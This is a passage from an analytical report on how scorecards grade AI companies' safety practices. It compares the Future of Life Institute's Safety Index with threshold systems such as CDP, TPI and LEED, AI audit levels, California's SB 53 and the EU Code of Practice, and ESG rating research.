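| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.78–0.84 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.52–0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20–0.26 |

Almost every score falls, but none by more than about 0.2 points. Google DeepMind would drop from a C to a C-, and Meta might drop from a D+ to a D. The order stays the same, except that Z.ai's and Alibaba's scores are too close to rank.

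The Safety Frameworks domain also covers documents, and removing it as well wouldn't change the order of the top four. Anthropic would score between 2.32 and 2.49, and OpenAI between 2.00 and 2.17. The ranking could change only near the bottom, where xAI might fall behind DeepSeek, which has no framework.

This is fairly good evidence that disclosure grades don't determine who leads the index. It doesn't show that the other grades measure conduct, because companies also wrote most of the evidence on risk assessment and governance. Information Sharing covers lobbying as well as disclosure, and reviewers criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for opposing safety laws.

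### Where reviewers looked past the paperwork

Whistleblowing is the clearest case. The institute's staff scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the policy protects people who report violations of the safety framework. They based the items on international standards and added some about AI. The four leading companies got similar scores, but the panel gave them very different governance grades.

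| Company | Whistleblowing policy score (out of 10) | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | D+ |

Reviewers wrote that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were inconsistent with their policies. Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. An additive rubric that covered only the policy would not have captured this enforcement.

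The gap in grades has other causes too, because Governance also covers a company's legal structure and whether its policy is public. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, and Google and Meta don't. Without the reviewers' weights, nobody outside the panel can tell how much of Meta's low grade comes from its treatment of the former director.

Reviewers also have to decide how to weigh allegations. The sheet on Google includes a retaliation claim by a former sales employee in London, along with the fact that a judge later dismissed all of her claims. A careful reviewer would give that case little or no weight, but another might see a long list of disputes and lower the grade. A large company is also likely to have more disputes than a small one, even if it treats its employees equally well.

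Having a safety framework also earned only limited credit. xAI got a D with one, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- without one, partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams. Reviewers complained that xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to make decisions and that nothing connects its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing models. They judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

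In the Current Harms domain, reviewers marked companies down for reported harms even when their benchmark results were good. They cited lawsuits linking chatbots to users' suicides and a jury's finding against Meta over child safety. xAI got an F there after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. These judgements depend less on what companies write about themselves, although the lawsuits' allegations may turn out to be wrong.

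### Where paperwork still earned credit

Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators record whether a company or its staff signed or submitted something. They cover the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary report to the G7, the institute's own survey, and an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

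The survey indicator gives companies an incentive to answer, which helps the institute collect evidence. But a company can cooperate with a rater without being open with the public, and it might reasonably refuse to answer because it distrusts the index. The institute also describes the superintelligence statement as its own in one of the sheets, so a company's grade may partly depend on whether it agrees with the institute about policy.

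In practice, the credit seems to have been small. Z.ai answered the survey and signed the Seoul commitments, and its chief executive signed the superintelligence statement. Alibaba did none of these. Both got a D for information sharing, so their scores differ by less than 0.3 points in that domain and 0.05 points overall. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, while DeepSeek signed neither, and both got a D-. Other differences between the companies in each pair may have cancelled out the credit. For example, Mistral's leaders have publicly dismissed warnings about extreme risks.

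Companies without a framework could also gain a little credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for having joined relevant commitments. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework but hasn't, so its signature is weak evidence of risk reduction. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Mistral still got an F in that domain, so any credit it received for signing was less than 0.7 points.

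Survey answers can count for more when the underlying document is private. Google scored 5.6 for whistleblowing and OpenAI scored 5.4, although OpenAI publishes its policy and Google's score rests largely on what it told the institute. Reviewers' sheets also included Anthropic's unverified claim to the institute that it had "substantially implemented" its safety framework.

The Future of Life Institute's advice to companies also suggests that the easiest way to raise a low grade is to write documents. Its website lists steps that could raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". For Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the three steps are to publish a safety framework and to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. The advice for the leading companies is harder to satisfy with documents. The institute advises OpenAI, for instance, to remove its executives' power to overrule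 its safety advisory group. Publishing a framework is a reasonable first step for a company without one, but a company that wanted only to escape an F could probably do so with documents alone.

### How reviewers treated missing evidence

Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported mistreatment of whistleblowers at these companies.

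Both positions are defensible, because a company with no reported cases may treat its employees well, have employees who are too afraid to speak, or get less attention from reporters. But a middling grade for silence gives companies a reason to publish nothing, while an F gives them a reason to publish something, even if it is only a page about their values.

All three companies got an F in governance, so the reviewers who criticized companies for not disclosing information seem to have prevailed. But the grade may hide disagreement among the reviewers. If three reviewers gave a company an F and a fourth gave it a C, the average would be 0.5, which is still an F.

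Alibaba did slightly better than these three, with a D-, although it had dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. The most likely reason for the higher grade is Alibaba's code of ethics, which describes a reporting channel and forbids retaliation. If so, Alibaba earned a higher grade with a short document and a bad record than the other three did with neither.

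Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, partly because binding rules and government standards play a larger role in China. To make the comparison fairer, the institute's sheets describe Chinese law alongside the companies' own disclosures. This helps reviewers understand why a document is missing, but it can also give a company credit for rules it had to follow. The institute acknowledges that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

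### Whether graders reward length

Someone who gives a single overall mark may reward length without intending to. Les Perelman, a writing director at MIT, compared the length of sample essays from the SAT, an American college admissions test, with their marks. He found that grading by length alone would have produced the same mark over 90% of the time, as Michael Winerip reported in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (2005). As with company documents, this correlation is only weak evidence that graders reward length itself, because students with more to say also write more.

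Experiments with AI graders can separate length from content, because researchers can add words without adding substance. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of that list to each. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the padded answer as better in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

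Researchers can also correct scores for length after grading. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had an AI grader compare a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The model won 23% of the comparisons when told to be concise and 64% when told to give detail. A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to 42–52%. The graders in both experiments are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the large gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is a good reason to test any AI grader with padded documents before using it on safety frameworks.

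These findings concern essay markers and language models rather than experts on AI safety, so they don't show that the Safety Index rewards length. Its summary sheets offer some protection, since a company that doubles the length of a report without adding facts shouldn't get a longer entry. They offer less protection against rewarding companies for listing more kinds of tests. OpenAI's entry on biological risk lists nine kinds of evaluation, while Anthropic's lists five. Two reviewers praised OpenAI for covering the most risks, and the institute ranks it first in risk assessment, although its letter grade there is the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. That credit is fair if the extra tests found something the others would have missed, but a reviewer can't easily tell that from a list.

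AI can also help with an earlier step, finding the evidence. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents meaningfully improved the search for the 2025 transparency index but could not replace human researchers, and the team reviewed everything the agents retrieved. This is a sensible division of labour. An agent can find a disclosure that a person would miss on an obscure web page, which helps companies that publish information there. But if the agent also brings back every passage that mentions safety, the companies that write the most will have the most material on file, and a person still has to decide which passages contain a fact.

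### GovAI's proposal for structured judgement

A rubric can give expert graders more structure than the Safety Index does without being a long checklist. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded separately.

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
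| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for surprises and mistakes? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company realistically do what it promises? |
| Adherence | Compliance | Is the company likely to do it? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people responsible have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
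| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders review the framework and audit its use? |

The rubric divides these criteria into 21 indicators. For robustness, for example, graders consider whether the company leaves a safety margin, uses several methods in case one fails, looks for weaknesses in its own framework, and keeps the framework up to date. Graders use the indicators to guide their judgement but don't score them separately.

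Grades run from A to F, including an E. Each grade describes how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it has for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A framework graded C meets the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes require.

Two features make the rubric harder to satisfy with extra text. The credibility grade depends on evidence that the measures would work, so a company can't earn a high grade just by describing them at length. For transparency, graders should prefer commitments that are as short and precise as possible. That criterion also calls for enough detail that an outsider could carry out the framework, so long documents can still do well if the detail is useful.

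Feasibility could be easier to exploit, because a company can make its commitments more feasible by promising less. This should lower its credibility grade, and readers can see the tradeoff as long as the two grades stay separate.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly for this reason. They give the example of a framework that gets Fs for both credibility and robustness and As for everything else. They say such a framework would not be praiseworthy, since following it would not keep risks acceptable. Under the Safety Index's points system, however, five As and two Fs would average 2.86 (20 / 7), which is a B- and higher than any company's overall grade in the index.

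They recognise that readers may average the grades anyway, and they suggest a formula in a footnote. It multiplies the score in each of the three categories by a weight, then multiplies the results together. As with a geometric mean, a zero in one category would make the total zero. But unlike in a weighted geometric mean, the weights would not affect the ranking, because tripling the weight on effectiveness triples every company's total.

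The rubric could support three kinds of assessment. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each framework separately. In a Delphi study, they grade the frameworks, see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. In an audit, a smaller group gets access to confidential documents and can interview staff.

Surveys are the cheapest way to grade companies, but a grader who sees only public documents has little basis for judging whether safety staff have enough money or independence. Delphi studies can correct misunderstandings, although participants may defer to the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. Audits provide the best evidence on whether a company follows its framework, but they are slow and depend on the company's cooperation. The Safety Index most resembles a survey, but it has seven reviewers instead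 of more than 20.

Alaga and colleagues wrote when only four companies had published frameworks, and offered the rubric for others to use and criticise. They graded only invented frameworks to illustrate the rubric, so the paper doesn't show whether experts would agree on grades for real ones. They expect disagreement, especially over the middle grades, because ideas like robustness are hard to measure.

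### The price of expert discretion

Expert discretion lets a panel respond to things the rubric's writers didn't foresee. It also makes the grades harder to game, because a company can't calculate how many points a new policy will earn if it doesn't know how reviewers will weigh it. A policy that contradicts the company's record may earn very little.

Without fixed weights, reviewers may apply different standards to different companies. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator on military use for all nine companies, but reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, whose military work they called "questionable". xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", and Mistral also seeks defence work. Reviewers may have taken this into account without mentioning it, but a fixed weight would have ensured that military use counted towards every company's grade.

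A related problem is the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of a company influences their grades on separate questions. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company might read its ambiguous test reports more generously than another company's. The same three companies lead all six domains, which is consistent with a halo effect. But these companies also have large safety teams, which would help them in every domain.

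Meta's grades suggest that any halo effect is limited. Meta came fourth overall but got a D- for current harms, a full letter grade below Z.ai and Alibaba, which both got a C-. The institute reduces the risk of a halo effect by not having every reviewer grade every domain. Hiding the companies' names would be a stronger safeguard, but experts would recognise most companies from the details of their models.

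Reviewers' own theories of AI safety can also influence grades. One reviewer argued at length against relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". This is a reasonable position, but many researchers disagree, and a different panel would probably give a better grade to a company that has invested heavily in interpretability. The institute accepts that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements. A larger panel would make the grade depend less on any one person's views, unless the institute chose people who all shared them.

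Outsiders can't measure how serious these problems are, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A company that gets four Cs has the same average as one that gets two Bs and two Ds, even though the reviewers agreed only about the first. The transparency index team, by contrast, publishes how often its scorers agree.

Confidentiality may make the experts franker, because they work in a small field where AI companies fund research and hire students. But the institute could keep each expert's grades confidential and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain. It could also ask a second panel to grade the same sheets. If that panel ranked the companies very differently, readers would know that much of the ranking depends on who does the grading.

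## Thresholds and required minimums

The Safety Index lets each expert decide how much a missing test should lower a company's grade. A threshold rubric sets one rule in advance for every company. Whether that rule encourages safety work depends on what the minimum covers and how hard it is to meet with documents alone.

### A pass mark, a ladder and a cap

Suppose a company scores 100% for its safety framework, 20% for testing and 90% for safeguards. If the pass mark is an average of 60%, the company passes with 70% despite its poor testing.

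In a ladder scoring system, a company must reach a set standard on each step before it gets credit for the next. For example, the steps might be framework, testing and safeguards, in that order, with 80% required on each. A company that passes the framework step but scores below 80% on testing would then get no credit for its safeguards, even if they are good.

A cap limits the grade of any company that lacks a required item. For example, a scorecard could give a D at most to any company that scores below 50% for testing.

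The ladder and the cap both penalise the missing tests, but they treat documents differently. A company with excellent tests and safeguards but no published framework could do well under the cap, but it would stay on the bottom step of the ladder. A publisher who puts documents at the bottom of a ladder makes disclosure a condition for any credit for safety work.

A pass mark keeps the main weakness of adding up points. With a pass mark of 0.6, company A from the earlier example would pass on the strength of its documents, and company B, which does far more safety work, would fail. Raising the pass mark helps only beyond a certain point. If an item has weight *w* and the pass mark is *P*, a company with full marks on everything else needs a score on that item of

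1 − (1 − *P*)/*w*,

or nothing at all if the result is zero or negative. When safety practice has a weight of 0.3, any pass mark up to 0.7 lets a company pass without it. A pass mark of 0.8 requires a practice score of one third, and 0.9 requires two thirds. If an indicator is worth one point out of 100, a company can skip it and still reach a pass mark of 99.

### How CDP grades companies on climate

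CDP is a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies on behalf of investors and large buyers, and its climate grades combine all three kinds of threshold. It scores each company's answers to a questionnaire at four levels. CDP (2024) set these bands for climate change:

| Level | What the score measures | Lower grade | Higher grade | Needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | How complete the answers are | D- (1–49%) | D (50–79%) | 80% |
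| Awareness | How thoroughly the company has assessed its environmental issues | C- (1–44%) | C (45–79%) | 80% |
| Management | Evidence of action | B- (1–44%) | B (45–79%) | 80% |
| Leadership | Best practice | A- (1–79%) | A (80–100%) | Top level |

A company that scores 79% for disclosure gets a D, even if it would have scored 100% at every other level. One more percentage point could raise its grade to an A. CDP designed the ladder this way to encourage complete reporting and to discourage companies from excelling in one area while neglecting others. In its 2026 guidance, CDP keeps the same structure and tells companies that the overall score reflects the quality of their disclosure, not their absolute environmental performance.

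Within each level, a company still adds up points, so with a cut-off of 80% it can skip questions worth a fifth of the total. CDP limits this with "essential criteria", which a company must meet whatever its percentage. A company that fails one at the Management level, for example, gets a C at best. These criteria applied only to the top grade until 2024, when CDP extended them to every climate level above Disclosure. According to KPMG's *CDP releases 2026 questionnaires and deadlines* (2026), CDP added no new ones for 2026.

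The list from CDP (2024) includes these requirements for the two highest grades:

| Subject | Required for an A- | Required for an A |
|---|---|---|
| Transition plan | A plan consistent with 1.5°C of warming, or an intention to develop a transition plan within two years | A public 1.5°C plan, with oversight by the board |
| Checks on emissions data | A third party has verified 95% of emissions from the company's operations and purchased energy | A third party has verified 100% |
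| Emissions target (most sectors) | A near-term target that covers the whole company | A target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, or a cut of at least 4.2% a year |
| Electricity companies' generation | More than 25% from low-carbon sources | More than 55% from low-carbon sources |
| Electricity companies' investment | Some low-carbon investment, current or planned | At least 90% low-carbon, current or planned |

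These criteria differ in how easily a company can meet them with written statements. An electricity company can't reach 55% low-carbon generation without the power plants. But a company can satisfy the A- requirement for a transition plan by saying that it will write one, and an electricity company can satisfy the investment requirement with spending it plans for the next five years. In most sectors a company needs an emissions target for an A, but no essential criterion requires its emissions to have fallen.

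The requirement for third-party checks matters because CDP and its scoring partners don't verify companies' answers themselves. CDP can't afford to audit thousands of companies, but it can refuse an A to any company that hasn't paid a third party to check its emissions data. An AI scorecard could likewise refuse its top grade to any company that hasn't paid a third party to check its test results.

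The number of points a company needs for an A from CDP can change from year to year. CDP sets provisional cut-offs and may change them at any time before it releases the scores, so that the spread of grades reflects companies' current progress. In 2018, after a major revision of the questionnaire, CDP lowered the cut-offs for the Management and Leadership levels, so companies needed fewer points for an A than the year before (CDP, 2018).

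The number of companies with an A in at least one subject rose by over 70% in 2025, to 877, according to ESG Today's *CDP Reports 70% Jump in Companies Awarded Top Sustainability Reporting Scores*. CDP now lists 899 such companies, about 5% of those it scored. Companies may have improved their environmental practices, learned the criteria introduced the year before, or benefited from a change in the cut-offs. Learning is a plausible explanation because KPMG describes the 2025 changes to the questionnaire as relatively limited, but we can't tell from the count alone how much each factor contributed.

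### The Transition Pathway Initiative's two scores

The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), a project led by large investors, assesses companies' climate management separately from their emissions. Its research centre at the London School of Economics assigns each company a level for "management quality", using yes-or-no indicators and information the company has published.

In LSEG's *Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) Management Quality Scores*, a company at Level 0 doesn't recognise climate change as a significant issue for its business. The Level 1 indicators are whether a company recognises climate change as a relevant risk or opportunity and has a policy commitment to act. The Level 2 indicators are whether it has set emissions reduction targets and published its operational emissions. The higher levels cover operational decisions, strategy and, at Level 5, carrying out a transition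 plan.

A company normally has to satisfy every indicator on one level before it can move to the next. If it has set targets but hasn't published its operational emissions, it stays at Level 2, however good its strategy is. But a company could still climb several levels without cutting emissions, because the early levels cover acknowledgements, policies and targets.

The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) therefore assesses carbon performance separately. It compares a company's emissions intensity, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, with paths for the company's sector that are consistent with international climate goals. TPI's *Management Quality and Carbon Performance Version 5.0* (2023) sets out both methods. An electricity company might reach Level 4 for management while its emissions intensity remains far above the 1.5°C path. TPI never adds the two results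 together, so an investor would see both, and a better policy can't raise the emissions score.

The emissions score still relies partly on promises. TPI uses a company's own targets to project its future emissions, so an ambitious target can improve the projection before the company has done anything to meet it. Past emissions are firmer evidence, but those figures also usually come from the company.

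The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that ranks large companies, marks down plans without action more directly, with a grade called "inconsequential planning". The grade applies to companies that have valid targets, a transition plan and board oversight, but show no evidence of investing in low-carbon equipment or research and lack a satisfactory emissions record. Under many additive rubrics, the same companies would earn a good share of the points for their targets, plans and oversight.

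### What builders do near a cut-off

If a grade depends on reaching a certain score, companies have a strong reason to reach that score and little reason to exceed it. Some of the best evidence that they behave this way comes from LEED, a certification system for environmentally friendly buildings. Builders earn points for features such as energy efficiency, water savings and sustainable materials. In recent versions, a building needs 40 of 110 points for basic certification, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum.

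Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, found that buildings' LEED scores clustered just above the certification cut-offs, with fewer just below. Pearson (2014), in *Data Show Plaque Thresholds Push LEED Projects Higher*, points out that under an older version of LEED, 38 points earned Silver and 39 earned Gold, although one extra point makes little difference to a building's performance. If builders cared only about cost-effective improvements, scores should have been spread smoothly across the cut-off, so the clustering suggests that some builders were aiming for the higher rating.

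A later analysis in the trade magazine Building Enclosure covered the scores of 30,000 new building projects over four years.

| Level | Minimum score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 40 | 48 |
| Silver | 50 | 51 |
| Gold | 60 | 60 |
| Platinum | 80 | 83 |

The average score at each level was three to six points above the minimum. This is weak evidence for Silver, where scores spread evenly from 50 to 59 would average 4.5 points above the minimum. The evidence is stronger for Gold, where scores spread evenly from 60 to 79 would average 9.5 points above it. Some of that difference could arise because high scores are harder to reach, but this wouldn't explain why the most common score was exactly 60.

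The basic level doesn't fit the pattern, because its most common score was 48, two points short of Silver. Some of these builders may have aimed for Silver and lost points when reviewers rejected part of their evidence. That risk would explain why others aim a point or two above the threshold.

Clustering isn't necessarily bad. Matisoff and colleagues concluded that the marketing value of a higher level led builders to upgrade buildings that would otherwise have fallen just short. The cut-offs therefore produced greener buildings, at least as LEED measures them. But the incentive was strongest for buildings just below a cut-off. A builder who expected to score 65 had much less to gain from three more points than one who expected 58.

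Because LEED adds up points, a builder can also reach a certification threshold by earning whichever points are cheapest. LEED limits this with prerequisites, including a minimum energy standard, that every certified building must meet and that earn no points. An AI company two points short of a better grade could likewise choose to publish a cheap document instead of running an expensive test. If the scorecard set a required minimum for testing, the company would have to run the test.

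### AI Assurance Levels

If a threshold requires testing, someone still has to confirm the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an outside audit of an AI company. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). His co-authors include people who worked on SaferAI's ratings, GovAI's rubric and the transparency index, although they don't all endorse every claim.

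| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Outside testing with limited access, mainly of a particular system, and heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
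| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access and checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AAL-4 would give "treaty-grade" assurance, the kind rival governments might need before trusting each other's claims about AI.

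Independent auditors would do the checking at every level. Depending on the level and the scope of the audit, they might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, training records, the division of computing power between projects, and minutes of decisions. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. AVERI doesn't mainly intend to do this work itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank, with plans for a few pilot audits.

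Auditors also need oversight, because they may be lenient with a company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing jobs and jobs at the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

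An assurance level describes the quality of the evidence, not the safety of the company. Suppose an AAL-2 audit finds that a company skipped half of its planned bioweapons tests, while an AAL-1 audit finds nothing wrong at a competitor. Readers can be more confident in the findings about the first company, but those findings show that its testing is poor. A scorecard that gave extra points for an AAL-2 audit, whatever the result, would reward the first company for paying an auditor.

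An assurance level would work better as a requirement for counting evidence. For instance, a company might get no more than a C for testing unless an AAL-2 auditor had confirmed its tests, and its grade could still be lower if the results were bad. This would stop a policy team from earning a B by writing a convincing account of tests that nobody had run, which no scoring formula could do by itself.

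If a scorecard requires AAL-2 audits, honest companies might be unable to get the grade they deserve because few qualified auditors exist. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly, but they also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Requiring audits too soon could encourage that, because companies would need them faster than good auditors could provide them.

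Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A scorecard could then remove a grade that depends on an audit once the company replaces the model or safeguards the auditors examined.

### Whether the law rewards weak promises

Companies already face one kind of threshold test, since they either comply with the law or break it. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer violates the safety framework it must publish. Critics can argue that this rewards developers for publishing frameworks that promise very little.

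Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model for 30 days before release. It keeps this promise for nine models but releases the tenth after 20 days of testing. A competitor promises to involve outside experts only "where appropriate" and never does. The first company has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the competitor may have complied fully. A scorecard that gave a point for compliance would then rank the competitor higher, even though only the first company had outside experts test its models.

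The argument is right about the framework's content. SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law sets no maximum for a capability threshold and no minimum number of tests.

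But the law also imposes duties that don't depend on what the company promised. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators when it releases a new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also regularly send the state summaries of how it has assessed the risks from using its models internally. It can't punish employees who raise certain safety concerns. Nor can it make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

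These duties make a weak framework less useful for hiding a problem, because a developer that promises almost nothing still has to report incidents. However, most of the duties concern disclosure, so a company can comply while taking large risks, as long as it describes those risks accurately and keeps its promises.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more substantive requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU AI Act binds every company that offers such models in Europe. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models.

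| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Incidents involving weapons, serious crimes by AI or loss of control that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus other serious risks the company identifies |
| Capability thresholds | Describe how the company sets them | Define measurable levels of risk and justify them |
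| Outside testing | Describe how the company uses it | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Release when risk is too high | No general ban | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable under the company's own criteria |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

A signatory couldn't satisfy the code by writing "we may consider pausing development if risks are severe". The company has to state how it would measure the risk and what level it would accept, then act on the result. The code doesn't set an exact level of acceptable risk, so a company could still choose a lenient one, but it has to give its reasons to the EU's AI Office, which can question them.

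The code is harder for scorecard raters to use than SB 53. The AI Office receives the full framework and a detailed report on each model, while the public may get only summaries. Raters can see that a company has signed, but usually not whether it follows the code. Under SB 53, California's attorney general may choose not to pursue a violation, so the absence of a fine is weak evidence of compliance. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, which may give raters stronger evidence.

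A scorecard shouldn't give many points for what the law already requires. Once every large developer in California must publish a framework, having one no longer separates careful companies from careless ones. It makes more sense to treat legal compliance as a minimum and cap the grade of any company that has committed a serious violation. The scorecard would also need to require certain promises, such as measurable thresholds and outside tests, so that it doesn't favour companies that promise nothing. The competitor that promised tests "where appropriate" would then fail whether or not it had kept its promise.

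### The costs of a line

Thresholds discard information. Under CDP's bands, a company whose Management score rises from 46% to 78% keeps the same B, while one that goes from 79% to 80% can move up a level. In TPI's system, a company that lacks one indicator may be on the same level as one that lacks several. Publishing the underlying scores next to the grade would solve most of this problem, though many readers will look only at the grade.

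Small rating errors also matter much more near a cut-off. Suppose a company deserves 81% and the cut-off is 80%. If raters' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the company has about a 31% chance of falling short. For a company that deserves 85%, the chance is less than 1%. Companies close to the cut-off therefore have good reason to dispute their scores, and CDP runs an appeals process. According to its *FAQs*, CDP also offers members of a support programme a final review of their draft answers before the deadline. This may improve the answers, but it could also help a company reach the cut-off without any change in its environmental practices.

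Raters can limit disputes by checking borderline cases more carefully. According to LSEG's *Management Quality Scores Methodology*, a second, more experienced analyst reviews every assessment, partly to catch mistaken changes in companies' scores. AI scorecards cover so few companies that two teams could independently check every required item.

Setting the minimum is harder. If it is too low, the threshold changes little because almost everyone passes, as when a company only has to say it intends to write a transition plan within two years. Companies may stop trying if the minimum is too high for them to reach. A minimum based on outcomes can also penalize companies for their starting point. An electricity company that raises its low-carbon share from 5% to 24% can't get above a B from CDP, because an A- requires more than 25%. A competitor that has relied on old hydroelectric dams for decades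 can meet that criterion without building anything. AI companies with less capable models would have a similar advantage if a scorecard required a low level of dangerous capability.

Finally, a company that has passed may see no reason to improve. If an AI scorecard requires outside testing for a B, a company could hire the cheapest acceptable tester and stop there. Adding higher thresholds would help, but companies could stop at each of those too. A publisher could instead use the minimum only to decide who qualifies for a B and keep scoring the quality of tests above it, so that better tests would still raise a company's score.

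## What ESG ratings show about disclosure and performance

There are very few independent records for checking an AI scorecard's grades against what companies do. ESG raters have scored companies for more than twenty years, and researchers can compare those scores with government records of fines, accidents and pollution. These comparisons are the best evidence available on what happens when raters rely mostly on companies' own documents.

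### Scores, violations and emissions

*Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) tested whether American mutual funds that call themselves ESG funds hold better-behaved companies. It compared 147 of these funds with 2,428 other funds from the same managers between 2010 and 2018. For each fund, it calculated the share of its money in companies that regulators had penalised under federal law that year. For example, a fund with $10 in companies with labour violations and $30 in companies without any would get 25%.

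| Share of a fund's holdings in companies that... | Average fund | ESG funds compared with the same manager's other funds |
|---|---|---|
| had any federal violation | 51% | 2.6 points higher |
| had a labour violation | 37% | 3.8 points higher |
| had an environmental violation | 15% | No clear difference |
| had a consumer protection violation | 13% | 2.3 points lower |
| published their direct emissions | 63% | 9.3 points higher |

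ESG funds were more likely to hold companies that published their emissions, but those companies didn't emit less. Their direct emissions per dollar of revenue were not clearly different. Their emissions from suppliers, customers and other indirect sources were higher by about 14% of the average.

The ESG funds' holdings had better ESG scores from KLD and Asset4, the two largest raters at the time. Raghunandan and Rajgopal therefore looked at what raised a company's score, mainly by comparing the same company across years. When a company published its direct emissions, its Asset4 score was 3.9 points higher. That is nearly as large as the ESG funds' 4.5-point lead over other funds on Asset4 scores. Federal fines had no detectable effect on the score, and companies with lower emissions per dollar of revenue didn't score higher.

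The study also used a Bloomberg measure of how much a company discloses, regardless of whether the information is good or bad. A score ten points higher on that measure was associated with an Asset4 score 3.5 points higher. KLD's scores also rose with disclosure, but the link was weaker.

This is close to the evidence that would show an AI scorecard rewards disclosure, which is a score that rises when a company publishes more but its conduct stays the same. But fines measure conduct imperfectly. Regulators miss many violations, and the median labour penalty was under $20,000, so a fine may reflect a minor lapse. A company could also have improved in ways that neither fines nor emissions show.

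The comparison between funds also doesn't adjust for company size, although it does adjust for the industries each fund invests in. A company with 500 sites has more chances to break a safety rule than one with five, and probably has more staff to write reports. The ESG funds' record could therefore be worse partly because they hold larger companies. The analysis of individual companies' scores is less vulnerable to this problem because it adjusts for sales.

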